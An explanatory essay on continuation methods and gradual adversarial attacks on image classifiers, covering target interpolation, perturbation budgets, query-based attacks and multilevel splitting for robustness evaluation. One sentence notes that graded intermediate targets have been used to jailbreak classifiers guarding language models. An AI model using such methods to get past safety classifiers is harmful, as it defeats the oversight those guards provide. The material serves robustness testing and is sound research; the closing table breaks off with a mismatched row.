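# Why gradual target interpolation breaks robust classifiers

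## What is a gradual attack on a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels messages as spam or legitimate mail, and an image classifier labels photographs as "cat", "dog", "truck" and so on. People can fool both by altering the input. According to a taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers demonstrated this on simple spam filters in 2004, and two groups independently found an effective way to do it to neural networks in 2013. With images, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice.

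Most attacks of this kind are direct searches, which aim at the wrong label from the first step. In a gradual attack, the attacker first solves an easier version of the problem, then makes it a little harder and starts again from the last solution, repeating this until the problem is the original one.

### Scores, regions and boundaries

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier turns this list into one score per label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. *SDM* (2026), which presents a tool for testing robustness, writes the scores for an image x as f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. Many classifiers also rescale their raw scores, known as logits, into probabilities that add up to one.

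We can treat every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. The points that receive the same label form a decision region. A decision boundary separates two regions where their labels' scores tie. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) write it as the set of points where fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x), though only the points in that set where the two tied scores also beat all the others separate one region from another. For a single label, we can picture the score as a height above each point. The resulting surface is that label's decision landscape, and an attacker who wants the label "dog" tries to climb the landscape for "dog".

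The margin of an image is the score of its correct label minus the score of an incorrect label, usually the highest-scoring one. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. When the margin is zero, the image is on the boundary between the two labels.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. If the original is x and the change is δ, the attacker submits x + δ. The limit, called the perturbation budget ε, caps the size of δ as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ₀ norm is the count of numbers changed. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from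 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8.

The budget is a rough stand-in for the requirement that a person would still see the same thing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A classifier could resist them and still fail on a rotated photograph.

Why should eight steps out of 255 matter to a classifier that is right by a wide margin? Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, use an estimate that makes the reason visible:

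lowest margin within reach ≈ margin − ε × (sum of the margin's slopes, signs ignored, over all the numbers in the image)

Suppose the margin is 5 and changes at a rate of 0.1 per unit for each of the 3,072 numbers. Moving one number by 8/255 in its harmful direction lowers the margin by about 0.003, too little to change the label. Moving all of them by that amount, each in its harmful direction, lowers the margin by about 9.6, so the label flips. This estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly, so it holds only over short distances, but the attacks considered here are limited to short distances.

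*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) defines an untargeted attack as one that succeeds with any wrong label, and a targeted attack as one that has to produce a particular label chosen beforehand. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes from earlier work that targeted attacks typically need larger changes. This makes sense because the nearest boundary around a photograph of a cat may well lead to "dog", and an attacker who needs "truck" then has to change the photograph more.

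The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. For each training image, the developer runs an attack within the budget to find the change that most increases the loss, a number that is large when the classifier is wrong. The developer then adjusts the classifier to lower the loss on the altered image with its correct label, and repeats this over the whole training set. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found that adversarial training pushed it farther from the images and made it flatter. The choice of training method mattered more than the choice of network architecture. According to NIST, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and generating fresh attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation.

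A robust classifier, in the strict sense, gives an input the same label under every change within the budget. Adversarial training is meant to produce such a classifier but cannot guarantee it, because the developer trains only against the changes that the inner attack finds.

### What the attacker can see

How hard an attack is depends heavily on what information the attacker gets from the classifier. With full access, called white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient in one calculation. The gradient is the slope of any score with respect to every number in the image. The main reason to study such an attacker, as NIST explains, is to test a system against the worst case.

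An attacker who sees only scores has to estimate the gradient by querying the classifier with altered images. The simplest method raises and lowers each number in the image separately and compares the resulting scores. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, this takes 536,406 queries per gradient, according to Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. They instead made random changes to the whole image and used 50 queries per estimate.

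At the last level, the attacker sees only labels. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) works under this restriction. Each query returns the top label, with no probabilities and no gradient. Deep inside a region of inputs that share a label, every small change gets the same answer, so the attacker has no signal, meaning no difference in the classifier's answers that shows which of two candidates is better. The answers begin to differ only near a boundary. Attacks therefore need many more queries. Targeted attacks by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries with scores for every label and 2.7 million with the top label alone.

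### Direct search and gradual attack

An attacker wants a classifier with two labels, "cat" and "dog", to label a photograph of a cat as "dog". The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255.

A direct search starts at the cat image. In its standard white-box form, projected gradient descent, the attacker computes the gradient and shifts every number in the image by a small fixed amount in the direction that favours "dog". The attacker trims any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit, then computes a new gradient and repeats. Jung and Szyller run 20 such steps in their tests. This works well if the score for "dog" rises from the cat image towards the dog region. The search stalls if the score is flat around the cat image, or if it peaks nearby at a point the classifier still labels "cat".

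A gradual attack can start from a photograph of a dog instead of the cat. The classifier already labels this photograph "dog", but it looks nothing like the cat. The attacker sets an allowed distance from the cat large enough to include the dog photograph, then reduces it slightly and moves every colour value that is now too far from the cat's value back to the new limit. If the label is still "dog", the attacker makes a few small changes that raise the "dog" score, so that the label is more likely to survive the next reduction, and reduces the distance again. If the label changes, the attacker returns to the last good image and tries a smaller reduction. When the allowed distance reaches 8/255, the image looks like the cat and the classifier still labels it "dog". Ilyas and colleagues built their attack on this scheme, shrinking the distance from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of about 0.001. In one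 demonstration, they turned a photograph of a dog into one of skiers that the classifier still labelled "dog".

Numerical analysts have an older name for the general idea, continuation or homotopy. They define a family of problems with a parameter t that runs from 0, the easy problem, to 1, the hard one. As t increases, the solution traces a curve called the solution path. In the cat example, t controls the perturbation budget, but an attacker can use it to vary other parts of the problem.

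One is the weight of a penalty. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, wanted to fool a classifier by changing as few numbers as possible, so they added a penalty for every number changed. If the penalty is high enough, the best solution is to change nothing. From there they lowered the penalty in stages, started each stage from the previous solution, and capped how many additional numbers could change at a time. Unlike the cat example, where the image has the wanted label from the start, their attack begins having achieved nothing, but the solution to the starting problem is known exactly, which is enough to begin a path.

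An attack can also change the sharpness of the landscape gradually. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations*, Xu (2025) transforms the heights to give high points extra weight, then replaces the height at each point with an average over a random cloud of points around it. A wide cloud smooths away small hills and can detect distant high ground that a narrow cloud may miss, but a narrow cloud shows the real landscape in more detail. Xu therefore starts with a wide cloud and shrinks it a little at every step. The method needs only scores, and one of its tests was a targeted attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the least likely label as the goal.

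The attacker can also change the target gradually. Suppose the classifier gives the cat photograph a probability of 99% for "cat" and 1% for "dog". The attacker starts with a target of 99 to 1, which the photograph already meets, then asks for 90 to 10, then 80 to 20, and so on to the final goal. Formally, the target at dial setting t is (1 − t) times the current output plus t times the desired one, so the technique is called target interpolation. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) applied the same idea of graded intermediate targets to classifiers that guard language models.

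One stage of a gradual attack may not lead to the next. In the cat example, the attacker may reach a distance at which no image close to the last one keeps the label "dog", even though suitable images exist elsewhere within the budget. The attack then fails, but this is weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

### Whether a fooling input exists, and whether a search can find it

A classifier may label some image within 8/255 of a cat photo "dog", but whether an attack finds that image also depends on the search method, its access to the classifier and the number of queries it makes. People often confuse the existence of such an image with an attack's ability to find it, and this causes most of the confusion about robustness. A gradual attack changes the search and leaves the classifier unchanged, so it cannot create a fooling input that did not already exist. If it succeeds within 8/255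 where a direct search failed, the classifier was never robust at that photo, and the direct search missed an existing fooling input.

A classifier is robust at an image if the correct label has the highest score everywhere within the budget. In principle, one could check this by finding the smallest margin within the budget and seeing whether it is above zero. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that solving this exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Some testers instead compute a cautious bound on the margin. If the bound is good enough, it gives a certificate, a proof that the label cannot change within a stated distance. Most testers simply attack the classifier and report its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it still labels correctly afterwards. A successful attack proves that a fooling input exists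 for that image, but a failed attack may have missed one, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true figure.

A weak attack can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, the well-regarded attack APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, though both nominally implement the same algorithm. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A developer who used the second library would have thought the same classifier much more robust. The scores are also relative to the best of these known attacks, and nobody knows how much all 102 missed.

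A classifier that is robust on average can also have weak spots. Jung and Szyller picked training images close to a boundary, replaced their labels with the runner-up class, and trained classifiers on the altered data. They then tested whether a small change to these images could make a classifier predict the original label. For one adversarially trained network, this worked on 91.10% of the relabelled images that the network had learned, while a conventional attack with the same budget worked on 36.82% of ordinary images. The comparison is uneven because they chose the images for their weakness and gave them wrong labels. It still supports their more modest point that a good average is not evidence about the worst cases.

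NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, including 13 that a single team bypassed. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that the measured robustness of many trusted models dropped significantly when two researchers released AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks. Rando and colleagues still regard robustness to small, bounded changes as largely unsolved.

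A common cause is gradient masking, where inputs that fool the classifier exist but the gradient the attacker computes doesn't help find them. This can happen without the developers intending it. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work showing that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain settings and so look more robust than it is. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes an especially clear case in classifiers that read images of ballots. After ordinary training, these models were often so confident that the computer rounded their two output probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. A tiny change to the image didn't change the rounded values, so the computed gradient was zero and gave the attack no direction to follow. Modifying the loss function fixed this without changing the classifiers or the inputs that could fool them.

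## How do continuation methods reach solutions that direct solving misses?

Rounding had wiped out the ballot classifiers' gradients, so attackers had no direction to follow. A search can also stall when every gradient is exact. Many equation solvers measure how far the current guess is from satisfying the equation, and accept only steps that do not increase this error. *Homotopy Methods*, a page in the online NEOS Guide to optimisation, explains that such a solver can get stuck where the error is lower than anywhere nearby but still not zero, because leaving that point would increase the error. Continuation methods are usually slower, but they can succeed on difficult problems where these solvers get trapped.

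In the *Introduction* to their textbook, Allgower and Georg (1990) trace continuation methods back at least to Poincaré's work in the 1880s, and their use for solving systems of nonlinear equations to Lahaye in 1934. Circuit designers use these methods to find the steady voltages and currents in a circuit. The program starts from a simple linear circuit and gradually turns on the nonlinear components, as *Probability-One Homotopy Methods for Nonsmooth Nonlinear Systems of Equations* (Watson, 2002) describes.

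### The equation of a solution path

Suppose the problem is F(x) = 0, where x is one number or a long list of them. We choose a function H(x,t) so that H(x,0) = 0 is easy to solve and H(x,1) = 0 is the original problem. Watson gives three common recipes, in which p is a starting point that the user picks and G is some simpler function:

- H(x,t) = t F(x) + (1 − t)(x − p)
- H(x,t) = t F(x) + (1 − t) G(x)
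- H(x,t) = F(x) − (1 − t) F(p)

With the first and last recipes, x = p already solves the starting problem. To minimise a function V, we take F to be the slope of V (its gradient, if x is a list), which is zero at every minimum. The slope is also zero at maxima, so we still have to check that the point we found is a minimum.

Let x(t) be the solution at parameter value t. Since H(x(t),t) is zero for every t, its total rate of change is zero as well. The chain rule then gives

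H_x · dx/dt + H_t = 0, and so dx/dt = −(H_x)⁻¹ H_t

Here H_t is the rate at which H changes as t increases with x fixed. H_x is the rate at which H changes with x, a single slope if x is one number and a square matrix if x is a list of numbers. A small increase in t pushes H away from zero, and the formula gives the change in x that brings it back. The formula is called the Davidenko equation, after Davidenko's 1953 paper on solving nonlinear systems.

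The derivation assumes there is a path x(t) to differentiate. The implicit function theorem gives conditions under which a path exists near a known solution. Keller (1986), in *Lectures on Numerical Methods In Bifurcation Problems*, lists three: x₀ is a solution at t₀, H_x is invertible there, and H and H_x are continuous nearby. Under these conditions, for every t close enough to t₀ there is exactly one solution near x₀, and it varies continuously with t.

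We can extend the path by applying the theorem again from the new solution. *On the typical and atypical solutions to the Kuramoto equations* (2022), a paper on coupled oscillators, lists three possible outcomes. The path may continue for all t, reach a solution where H_x has no inverse, or leave the region in which the problem makes sense, such as by going to infinity. For example, the equation (1 − 2t)x − 1 = 0 has the solution x = 1/(1 − 2t), which starts at 1 and grows without limit as t approaches 0.5. The final problem, −x − 1 = 0 at t = 1, has the solution x = −1, but this path never reaches it.

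### A landscape with two wells

Take the function

V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − x, with a = 3

Its graph has two valleys, or wells. The left one is lowest at x = −1.532, where V = −0.61. The right one is much deeper, with V = −4.06 at x = 1.879. A hilltop at x = −0.347, where V = 0.17, separates them.

A direct search that starts at x = −2 and always moves downhill goes right, because the slope x³ − 3x − 1 is −3 there. It stops at −1.532, where any small move leads uphill, so it ends in the wrong well even though it had the exact slope at every step.

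When a = 0, the function becomes x⁴/4 − x, which has a single minimum at x = 1. We follow that minimum as we raise a from 0 to 3. It satisfies H(x,a) = x³ − ax − 1 = 0, with a in place of t. Since H_x = 3x² − a and H_a = −x, the path obeys dx/da = x/(3x² − a).

| a | Position of the minimum | 3x² − a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.325 | 4.26 |
| 2 | 1.618 | 5.85 |
| 3 | 1.879 | 7.60 |

The path ends at the global minimum. It cannot break down because a = x² − 1/x along it, so 3x² − a = 2x² + 1/x, which is positive for every positive x. The left well appears only at a ≈ 1.89, near x = −0.79. By then the minimum we are following is at x ≈ 1.59, on the other side of zero.

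Plain descent with a = 3 would also have found the global minimum if it had started at x = 1. Continuation provided a starting point in the well containing that minimum by first solving a problem with only one well. In one dimension, we could have found such a point by trying a few random values. With the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, random starting points are much less likely to work.

### Predictor, corrector and step size

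A computer follows the path in separate steps. Suppose we know that x = 1 when a = 0 and want the solution at a = 1. The slope of the path at the known point is 1/3, so a straight-line guess, called the predictor, puts the solution at 1.333. The corrector then holds a fixed and improves the guess, usually by Newton's method, which replaces x with x − H/H_x. One round gives 1.3248 and another gives 1.3247, which is correct to four decimals. If we skip the predictor and start Newton's method from x = 1, it takes four rounds to get equally close.

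Skipping the corrector is riskier. Three straight-line steps without correction end at 1.911, while the true value is 1.879. The error is harmless here, but on a longer or more sharply curved path, such errors can lead the search to a different solution.

The remaining choice is the step size. SciML's *Continuation methods*, the documentation of a current software package, describes a simple rule that halves the step each time the corrector fails. The package can also adjust the step to keep the number of Newton iterations per point roughly constant, which avoids needlessly small steps where the problem is easy.

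Keller derives how large a step the implicit function theorem can guarantee. To a good approximation it is

1 / (4M²K₀K₁ + 2MK₂)

where M is the size of the inverse of H_x, K₀ the size of H_t, K₁ the rate at which H_x changes with x, and K₂ the rate at which H_x changes with t. At the start of our path, M = 1/3, K₀ = 1, K₁ = 6 and K₂ = 1, so the guaranteed step is about 0.3. We took a step of 1 without trouble, so the bound is cautious. Its main use is to show what makes a path hard to follow. As H_x approaches a point where it has no inverse, M grows without limit and the guaranteed step shrinks to nothing.

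### A bad route to the same problem

We can also reach the same final problem by keeping a = 3, replacing the term −x with −cx, and raising c from −4 to 1. At c = −4 the function again has only one well, with its minimum at x = −2.196, so this starting problem is as easy to solve as the other one.

As c rises, the minimum moves to −2 at c = −2, to −1.732 at c = 0, and to −1.532 at c = 1. The search ends in the shallow well, at the same place where the direct search got stuck. H_x is now 3x² − 3, and it falls from 11.5 to 4.0 without coming near zero, so every step succeeds and nothing triggers a warning.

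The right well appears at c = −2, around x = 1, far from the minimum we are following. The two wells are equally deep at c = 0, and after that the right one is deeper. The search stays in the left well because the path it follows stays there. This route is Watson's recipe F(x) − (1 − t)F(p) with p = −2.196, so it is not contrived.

Dunlavy and O'Leary (2005), in *Homotopy Optimization Methods for Global Optimization*, recommend a family of problems in which the well that is deepest at the end is also the deepest for as much of the path as possible. This criterion separates the two routes, because the right well is the deepest throughout when we raise a, but only for the last fifth of the path when we raise c. Applying the criterion requires knowledge of the landscape that someone with a hard problem seldom has.

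### Folds and arclength

As we raise c beyond 1, the left minimum and the hilltop move towards each other. They meet at a fold at c = 2, x = −1, and for larger c there is no solution nearby. At the fold, the solution path turns back towards smaller values of c, along the hilltop. Keller studies this cubic equation as a model of an animal population with migration, and finds that its folds lie on the curve a³ = (27/4)c². For a = 3, the folds are at c = 2 and c = −2.

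At a fold, H_x has no inverse while H_t is not zero. (When x is a list of unknowns, a fold requires that H_x map only one direction to zero and that no change in x alone can cancel H_t.) The step guaranteed by the step-size formula shrinks near the fold, from 0.44 at c = 1 to 0.048 at c = 1.9 and 0.005 at c = 1.99. It is always about half the remaining distance, so a program that never exceeds it will never reach the fold.

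A corrector that minimises V by moving downhill instead slides into the next well just past the fold, because the well it was in has disappeared. Dunlavy and O'Leary deliberately allow such jumps in their method. In our example, a jump would even make the bad route succeed: raising c to 2.1 lets the search slide to x = 2.01, and lowering c back to 1 then brings it to x = 1.879. But this success is luck, because in a landscape with many wells the slide can end in any of them.

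Arclength continuation is a more systematic remedy. It treats both x and c as unknowns and measures progress by distance along the curve, so that c can fall as well as rise. In Keller's version, called pseudo-arclength continuation, the program computes the direction of the curve at the current point (x₀, c₀) and adds a second equation:

ẋ₀(x − x₀) + ċ₀(c − c₀) = Δs

The pair (ẋ₀, ċ₀) is the curve's direction, scaled to length 1, and Δs is the step. The equation describes a line at right angles to that direction, a distance Δs ahead, and Newton's method looks for the point where the curve crosses it. At the fold H_x is zero, which would halt the ordinary corrector, but Newton's method now inverts the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which has an inverse.

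On the bad route, the curve is the S-shaped c = x³ − 3x. A program that follows it from c = −4 climbs to c = 2, goes back along the hilltop to c = −2, then turns again and climbs through the right well. It passes c = 1 three times, at x = −1.532, −0.347 and 1.879, and if it doesn't stop at the first solution, it can pick the lowest of the three. Keller proves that, under certain conditions at the edge of the region, a path built this way meets an odd number of solutions before it leaves. The program has to follow hilltops as well as valleys, so it can't rely on a search that only moves downhill, which would fall off a hilltop at once. The method also helps only if the wanted solution lies on the same curve. On the good route, where we raised a, the left well is on a separate curve, so following the first curve never reaches it.

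### Probability-one homotopies

Two branches of solutions can also cross. If we remove the −x term, the equation becomes x³ − ax = 0. For negative a its only solution is x = 0, but at a = 0 the path splits into three branches, x = 0, x = √a and x = −√a. Keller calls this a pitchfork bifurcation. At the crossing both H_x and H_a are zero, so the Davidenko equation gives no direction, and a program that continues along x = 0 ends up at a local maximum of the function whose derivative is x³ − ax.

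Any nonzero c, however small, removes the crossing, so the branches separate and each can be followed on its own. Folds survive a small change to the problem, but arclength continuation can handle them. Chow, Mallet-Paret and Yorke (1978) turned this into a method in *Finding zeroes of maps*. They included an arbitrary starting point p in H and showed that if p is chosen at random, the chance of running into a crossing is zero.

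Watson states the conditions for this to work:

1. H is twice continuously differentiable, and at every solution with t below 1, small changes to p, t and x can between them move H in any direction.
2. At t = 0 there is exactly one solution, and H_x has an inverse there.
3. At t = 1, H is the original function F.
4. For each p, the solutions for all t together stay within a bounded region.

Then for almost every p, a curve leads from the starting solution to a solution of F(x) = 0. By the parametrised Sard theorem, the first condition rules out crossings for almost every p, so the curve cannot stop or branch partway. It cannot run off to infinity, because the solutions are bounded, and it cannot return to t = 0, because the only solution there is its starting point, so it must reach t = 1. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) extends this argument to problems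 with several competing objectives.

On the two-well problem, the homotopy t(x³ − 3x − 1) + (1 − t)(x − p) meets all four conditions of the guarantee. Every starting point p to the right of −0.347 leads to the global minimum at 1.879, and every p to the left leads to the shallow well at −1.532. The only exception is the hilltop, p = −0.347, where the path runs into a crossing at t ≈ 0.27. The theorem holds, since the path fails from only one starting point, but p = −2 still leads to the shallow well. Plain descent has the same dividing point, so this homotopy gains nothing here over a direct search.

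The guarantee is only that continuation reaches some solution of F(x) = 0. When F is the gradient of a function with many local minima, that solution can be any of them, or even a local maximum. A convex function has no separate local minima, and Dunlavy and O'Leary note that continuation then finds the minimum from almost any starting point.

Finding an H that meets the conditions can also be hard, and *A Homotopy Method Based on Theory of Functional Connections* (2019) describes this as an open problem for general applications. Still, *Theory of Globally Convergent Probability-one Homotopies for Non-linear Programming* (2000) reports remarkable success on realistic engineering design problems, most of which were tried with these methods only after other algorithms had failed or performed poorly.

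### How much does it help in practice?

Dunlavy and O'Leary ran a standard direct method on 35 test problems, and it missed the correct solution on five. They tried continuation on those five, starting from a simple bowl-shaped function centred on the usual starting point and using up to 100 stages.

Continuation improved on the direct method in two of the five problems. In one, it found the global minimum of 124.36 in two stages, while the direct method had stopped at 2,020. In the other, the direct method had stopped at about 500 million, and continuation reached 146.18, close to the true minimum of 87.95. This took 81 stages and 7,675 function evaluations, compared with 45 evaluations for the direct method. Continuation brought no improvement on the remaining three problems, though on two of these the direct method was already within 0.0001 of the best value. Because the comparison covers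 only problems where the direct method had failed, it doesn't measure how often continuation would miss a solution that the direct method finds.

Adding small random changes at each stage and following several candidates at once gave better results. This version found the global minimum on all five problems, although it solved one of them only once in 100 runs until the random changes were larger.

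The choice of easy problem also mattered, and its resemblance to the hard problem was a poor guide to how well it would work. Two starting functions were compared for the target sin x + sin Nx, which adds a rapid oscillation to a slow wave. One was −sin x + sin Nx, which has the same rapid oscillation, and the other was a simple bowl-shaped function. As N grew and the number of local minima increased, the bowl-shaped function did clearly better, because the lowest point of −sin x + sin Nx is far from the target's, with many local minima in between.

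### Four conditions for success

A continuation method needs four things to succeed, and each has a counterpart in an attack on an image classifier.

**A final solution exists.** For an attacker, this is a fooling image within the perturbation budget, which no choice of route can create.

**The starting problem is easy to solve.** An attacker who wants the label "dog" can start from any photograph of a dog. But an easy start isn't necessarily a good one. In the two-well example, both starting problems had a single well, and only one led to the global minimum.

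A continuation method follows a path from the starting solution to the final one. The solution has to persist through each small change to the problem, or the method needs a way around the places where it doesn't. The theorems that guarantee a path also assume smooth functions, while many image classifiers contain units whose response has a kink at zero. Billups and Watson, in *A Probability-One Homotopy Algorithm for Nonsmooth Equations and Mixed Complementarity Problems*, handle kinks by constructing a homotopy H that is smooth until the end of the path, so kinks alone don't rule out a guarantee. The classifier would still have to meet the other conditions.

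**There is a signal to follow, and it is practical to obtain.** The Davidenko equation uses H_x, which for an attack on a CIFAR-10 image is a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix with more than nine million entries. Gradual attacks generally do without it and start each stage from the last image. This resembles the simplest form of continuation, which SciML advises almost never choosing because it fails at folds. Without white-box access, the attacker also has to query the classifier to get any signal.

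## Why does an intermediate target give a search something to follow?

In the two-well landscape, the direct search had the exact slope at every step and followed it into the wrong well. On a plateau, every candidate within reach gets the same score, so there is no slope to show which steps lead towards the goal. An attacker who sees only labels has this problem deep inside a decision region. The attacker lacks a signal, one of the four things a continuation method needs. An intermediate target can supply one, provided the attacker can check whether a candidate meets that target.

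### A lock with 20 switches

A lock has 20 two-way switches and opens only when all 20 are in the right position. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, so trying them one by one takes about 524,000 tries on average. A setting with 19 correct switches leaves the lock shut, just like a setting with none.

We now add a dial and a light. The dial selects a number k, and the light comes on if the first k switches are all correct. We turn the dial to 1 and push the first switch up. If the light comes on, we leave the switch there, and if it stays dark, we push the switch down. Either way, the first switch is now correct. We turn the dial to 2, do the same with the second switch, and continue through the rest. After 20 tests, we know the whole combination.

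The light gives us information about the combination that we would get from the plain lock only at the end. The settings of twenty unknown two-way switches contain 20 bits of information. A test with the light is equally likely to come out either way, so it yields one bit. The first try on the plain lock almost certainly fails, so it yields only about 0.00002 bits on average.

The light doesn't have to respond to every switch to be useful:

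| Where the light can confirm progress | Average number of tests |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 524,288 |
| After switch 10 | 1,025 |
| After every fifth switch | 66 |
| After every second switch | 22.5 |
| After every switch | 20 |

A single check halfway cuts the work by a factor of about 500, because we search 1,024 settings twice instead of a million once.

Without the light, nothing we do makes the lock easier to open. We can still set intermediate targets, such as getting five switches right, but we can't tell when we have met one. Each failed try rules out one setting and leaves the others equally likely, so the chance of opening the lock within m different tries is m/1,048,576, whatever order we choose. Practising on a lock with one switch, then on one with two, wouldn't help, because their combinations are unrelated to this one's.

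An attacker can aim for an intermediate target, such as 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", only if the classifier's output shows how close an image is to it. If the classifier returns only labels, the attacker can't measure progress until the image gets near a boundary, which is why some defenders try to hide the scores. With scores, the attacker can check every intermediate target, but a direct search could use the same scores. Interpolation then adds no information, and any benefit has to come from leading the search along a better path.

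### Credit for a partly correct answer

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates a version of the plain lock. Each organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, and it gains an advantage only if all 20 are right. Each of its 20 genes makes one connection present, makes it absent, or leaves it open. During its life, the organism tries random settings for the open connections and keeps the right combination if it finds it.

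An organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success per trial. With 15 correct and five open, the chance is 1 in 32. Correct genes therefore help long before all 20 are in place. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the simulation, learning gives value to a "partial, and otherwise useless" set of genes. With learning, the population evolved the right network after far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, while evolution without learning never solved the problem.

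How much learning saves depends on whether we count learning trials or organisms. Until some organism finds the right network, all of them do equally badly and selection has no differences to act on. That first discovery is a blind search, and by the argument above it takes at least 524,288 learning trials on average, summed over all the organisms. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a learning trial takes much less effort than producing a new organism. Selection can favour organisms with more correct genes only after the first one has succeeded, so the search has no slope to climb until then.

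The slope also has gaps, because an organism with a single wrong gene can never succeed, however many of its other genes are right. Near the top, the slope almost disappears, because an organism with only a few open connections finds their settings so quickly that fixing them in the genes brings little further advantage. The organism must also be able to recognise success, which Hinton and Nowlan assume.

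### Splitting a rare event into stages

Statisticians use intermediate targets to estimate the probability of rare events. The method is called multilevel splitting, and engineers know a close relative as subset simulation. Suppose a random trial succeeds with probability p, and that success requires passing K levels in order. Let pᵢ be the chance that a trial which has passed level i − 1 also passes level i. Then

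p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

Direct sampling takes about 1/p trials to produce one success. If we can work through the levels one at a time, keeping what we have achieved, we need about

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_K

trials. With six stages of probability 0.1 each, p is one in a million. Direct sampling then needs about a million trials and staged sampling about 60.

The lock with the light has 20 stages, each with probability 0.5. The formula gives 40 tests instead of 20 because it applies to random guesses, which can repeat a setting that has already failed.

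Adding stages helps only up to a point. For the same one-in-a-million event, three equal stages need 300 trials, 14 need about 38, which is the minimum, and 60 need about 76. The difficulty also has to be spread across the stages. If the first five have probability 0.9 each, the sixth must have a probability of about 0.0000017. The total is then around 590,000 trials, so the intermediate targets save less than half the work.

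All of these figures depend on the idealised assumption that after each stage we can draw fresh, independent samples from everything that has passed so far, using one trial per sample. This is easy with the lock, because we can keep the first k switches as they are and set the rest at random. Nobody has a comparable method for drawing a random image from all those that a classifier scores above some level.

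### Estimating how often a network fails

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used splitting to estimate the share of inputs on which a network fails. For an image classifier, they score each altered image by its margin with the sign reversed, so the classifier fails when the number reaches zero. Their main experiment ran as follows:

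1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the allowed range and score them.
2. Set the first level so that the top 10% pass.
3. Discard the rest, and copy survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, undoing any step that takes it below the level or out of the allowed range.
5. Set a new level and repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the pass rates together.

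The fourth step substitutes for the perfect sampling that the formula assumes. Without this step, the 10,000 inputs would soon be copies of a few ancestors.

They tested this on a network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Because the network is small, formal methods had already shown that 172 of the 500 properties to check could fail and the other 328 could not. Splitting found an example of failure for all 172, while direct sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight of the rarest. Neither method reported a failure where none existed. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for direct sampling.

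At these settings, each level takes about ten million evaluations of the network, far more than the ideal of ten given by the formula. Some of the extra evaluations are needed to produce an accurate estimate instead of a single example, and the rest are needed for the random steps. To find only one failing input, direct sampling takes fewer evaluations until failures become rarer than roughly one in 100 million.

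Webb and colleagues also tried larger inputs and networks. A CIFAR-10 classifier needed longer random walks than a classifier of handwritten digits, whose images have about a quarter as many pixel values. On a network with about two million parameters, the splitting estimates agreed with those from direct sampling and took five to fifteen minutes each, while direct sampling took about an hour.

If no failing input exists, the levels keep rising indefinitely, so the program stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a chosen threshold. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method less suitable where there is a real adversary. In one experiment on handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image, their threshold was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A region of failing images half as wide as the perturbation budget in every direction would fill only about 10⁻²³⁶ of the space within the budget.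 The program could therefore return zero even though an attacker with access to the gradient might find that region easily.

Splitting also depends on a graded score. If the network returned only "pass" or "fail", there would be no levels between the two.

### Borrowing failures from weaker systems

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for starting positions from which a simulated humanoid trained to stand would fall. Each attempt was pass or fail, and the humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, so random testing gave them almost nothing to learn from.

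Uesato and colleagues' solution, which they call a continuation approach, used earlier versions of the same humanoid. These had fallen much more often, and the training records included the starting positions that led to falls. They trained a second network on these records to predict how likely a fall was, given the starting position and the stage of training. To test the finished humanoid, they generated many random starting positions, ran it from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

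| | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 attempts | 5 attempts |
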